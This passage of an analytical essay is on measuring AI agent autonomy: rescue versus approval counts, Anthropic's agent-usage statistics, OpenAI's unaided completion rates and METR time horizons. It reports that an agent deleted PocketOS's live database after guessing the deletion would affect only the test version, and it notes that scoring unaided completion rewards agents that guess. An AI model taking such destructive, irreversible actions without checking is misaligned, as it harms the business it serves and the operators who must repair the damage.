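B therefore completes more tasks than A only if help comes more than two times in three. An operator who works office hours but runs agents around the clock should probably choose A.

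The comparison between A and B also depends on what help costs. Let r be the cost of a rescue and f the cost of an unfinished task, and suppose help always comes. If rescuers spend no time on the tasks that fail, A costs 20r + 10f and B costs 35r + 5f, so B is cheaper when f is more than 3r. But a rescuer seldom knows in advance which tasks are hopeless. If every task that an agent can't finish alone takes up one rescue, A costs 30r + 10f and B costs 40r + 5f, so B is cheaper when f is more than 2r. A rescue count that left out failed tasks, as the HITL load does for approvals, would make B look more expensive relative to A than it is. The robotics measure of intervention-efficiency avoids this problem because it penalizes poor performance after every intervention.

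If the 20 and 35 were approvals instead, the table would look the same, but neither agent would necessarily have broken anything. B would have needed approval on more tasks, perhaps because it handled more untrusted email. A more lenient security policy could then raise both agents' scores at k = 0 without any change to the agents. No policy change could do that for rescued tasks, because the agent would still not have completed them alone.

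### How people help agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use agents built on its Claude models. One part of the study covers 998,481 tool calls made by Anthropic customers' software. Claude judged each call from its context, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, while 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was almost always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, the record may include a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. The figure also covers any kind of involvement, so it doesn't show how often a person would be ready to repair an error. But it may miss some involvement too, because a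 customer may have people check the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

The other part of the study covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where the company can follow whole sessions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence that people were getting more done with less involvement, but weaker evidence that agents needed fewer rescues, because an intervention can also be an answer, a change of plan or a correction made before any damage is done.

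In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions by users in general, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help to go on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed what they wanted (5%). Most of the interruptions were therefore not rescues, even if every correction was.

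Experience changes the kind of help people give. New users used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) As users gain experience, agents would therefore appear more autonomous if scored by approvals and less autonomous if scored by interruptions.

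Anthropic also uses the length of a turn as a rough measure of autonomy. The median is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A turn ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. By this measure, an agent that works for 45 minutes on the wrong database is more autonomous than one that asks after five minutes which database to use. Anthropic also calls the measure imperfect, partly because a faster model would finish the same job in a shorter turn.

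### Why 0.8% of calls says little about dead ends

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which neither the agent nor any helper can undo. The example doesn't show how to label the deletion of a table that only an operator can restore. If Claude labeled such deletions reversible because a backup existed, the 0.8% figure understates how often an agent did something it couldn't undo itself.

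Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 of the 536 agent tools in their registry, or 21%, as irreversible. That share is higher than Anthropic's figure, but they counted tools and Anthropic counted calls. Agents make many calls just to read files or run tests, so both figures could be right even if the two studies defined "irreversible" the same way.

A bigger difficulty is going from calls to runs. Take 1,000 runs of 100 calls each. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, there are 800 of them. They could be spread over 800 runs with one in each, or packed into eight runs that do nothing but send emails. The share of runs with at least one irreversible call could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%. If each call were irreversible independently of the others, it would be

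1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

or about 8% for runs of only ten calls. Anthropic can't narrow this range for its customers' agents, because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. Its sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls per job.

Even the share of runs with an irreversible call wouldn't measure how many runs reach a dead end. An email to a customer can't be unsent, but most such emails are presumably what the user wanted and bring the agent closer to its goal. A run can also reach a dead end through calls that look harmless one at a time. For instance, an agent that drops a Snowflake table can restore it only during the retention period, and it may not notice its mistake until later. To count dead ends, somebody has to know the goal and follow the run to its end.

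### What "unaided" leaves out

Two reports from November 2026 score whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks at the company without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

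These figures resemble a completion rate at k = 0, with every kind of human intervention counted. "Without human intervention" excludes help from people but not from software. A task could still count as unaided if the agent reverted its own commit or a script restored a checkpoint after a crash, so the rate is compatible with any of the helper sets up to set 3.

Some of the remaining 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks may have needed only one sentence of advice, while a researcher may have had to redo others from the beginning. The rate at k = 1 could be 50% or 95%, and a company would need to know which to work out how many researchers it still needs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that people are "still central to AI development", which is compatible with either rate.

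Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI models, use a different scale, the *time horizon*, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

Anthropic describes METR's time-horizon test from before this update as an idealized setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. If the new tasks follow the same rule, the agent also gets no human help while it is working. A model that breaks something and repairs it in time still completes the task, so self-recovery counts toward its time horizon.

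Time-horizon tests involve no real-world consequences, which matters as much as the fact that they involve no people, because they leave out many of the errors that only a rollback, an undo or a human can fix. A long time horizon is strong evidence of what a model can do alone, but it doesn't measure how often the same model would need one of those fixes on a live database.

A time horizon also shouldn't be compared directly with the time an agent spends working, because it measures how long a task would take a person. At the start of 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic takes the two figures together as a sign that people give agents less freedom than they could handle, but some gap would exist even if people gave them complete freedom, because agents can work faster than people.

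### Whether asking for help should lower the score

There is a good case for excluding all help from an autonomy score. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so its unaided success rate is the best guide to what the operator will find in the morning. Someone worried about what an agent could do against people's wishes should also want to know what it can do without human help.

Measuring only what an agent can do without help can make it look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely by itself with another that fails alone but succeeds if a user clicks to approve one step. A safety framework that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as less dangerous, but the two pose about the same risk because anybody could provide the click.

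The opposing view is that knowing when to ask is part of doing a job well. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks and considers a model's ability to recognize its own uncertainty a safety property. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on those complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Its reasons for stopping included offering a choice between approaches (35%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). A competent employee would stop for many of these reasons too, and a more skilled agent would still have to ask for credentials it didn't have.

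The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database shows what is wrong with a score that penalizes every question. It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version. Suppose an agent in that position sees a 2% chance that the data is live. A question takes five minutes of somebody's time, while a wrong deletion takes the business offline for two days, or 2,880 minutes. If a minute of either is equally bad, going ahead without asking has an expected cost of

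0.02 × 2,880 ≈ 58 minutes

so the agent should ask. But under a score for unaided completion, a run with a question counts as a failure, and going ahead succeeds 98% of the time. Developers who trained or selected agents on that score would be favoring the ones that guess.

The same arithmetic shows why a measure should also count the time questions take. If the chance is 0.1%, going ahead loses about three minutes on average, while asking takes five. An agent that asks before every deletion would avoid the PocketOS accident but take up much of its operator's day. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so a high number of questions isn't evidence of good judgment, which requires telling the 2% cases from the 0.1% cases.

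This defense of asking applies much better to questions before an action than to rescues afterward. An agent that asks which database is live has recognized its uncertainty in time to prevent harm. An agent that reports a deleted table also helps, because a prompt and accurate report makes a restore more likely to work. But the operator supplies the snapshot and the permission to restore it, so a score that credited the agent with the whole recovery would be measuring the operator's backups.

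Researchers could separately measure how much an agent benefits from choosing when to ask a question. They could allow it one question per task and compare its results when it chooses the moment with its results when it must ask at a random step. If the agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with no question, 70 with a randomly timed one and 82 when it chooses the moment, then getting help at all adds ten tasks and the agent's timing adds another twelve.
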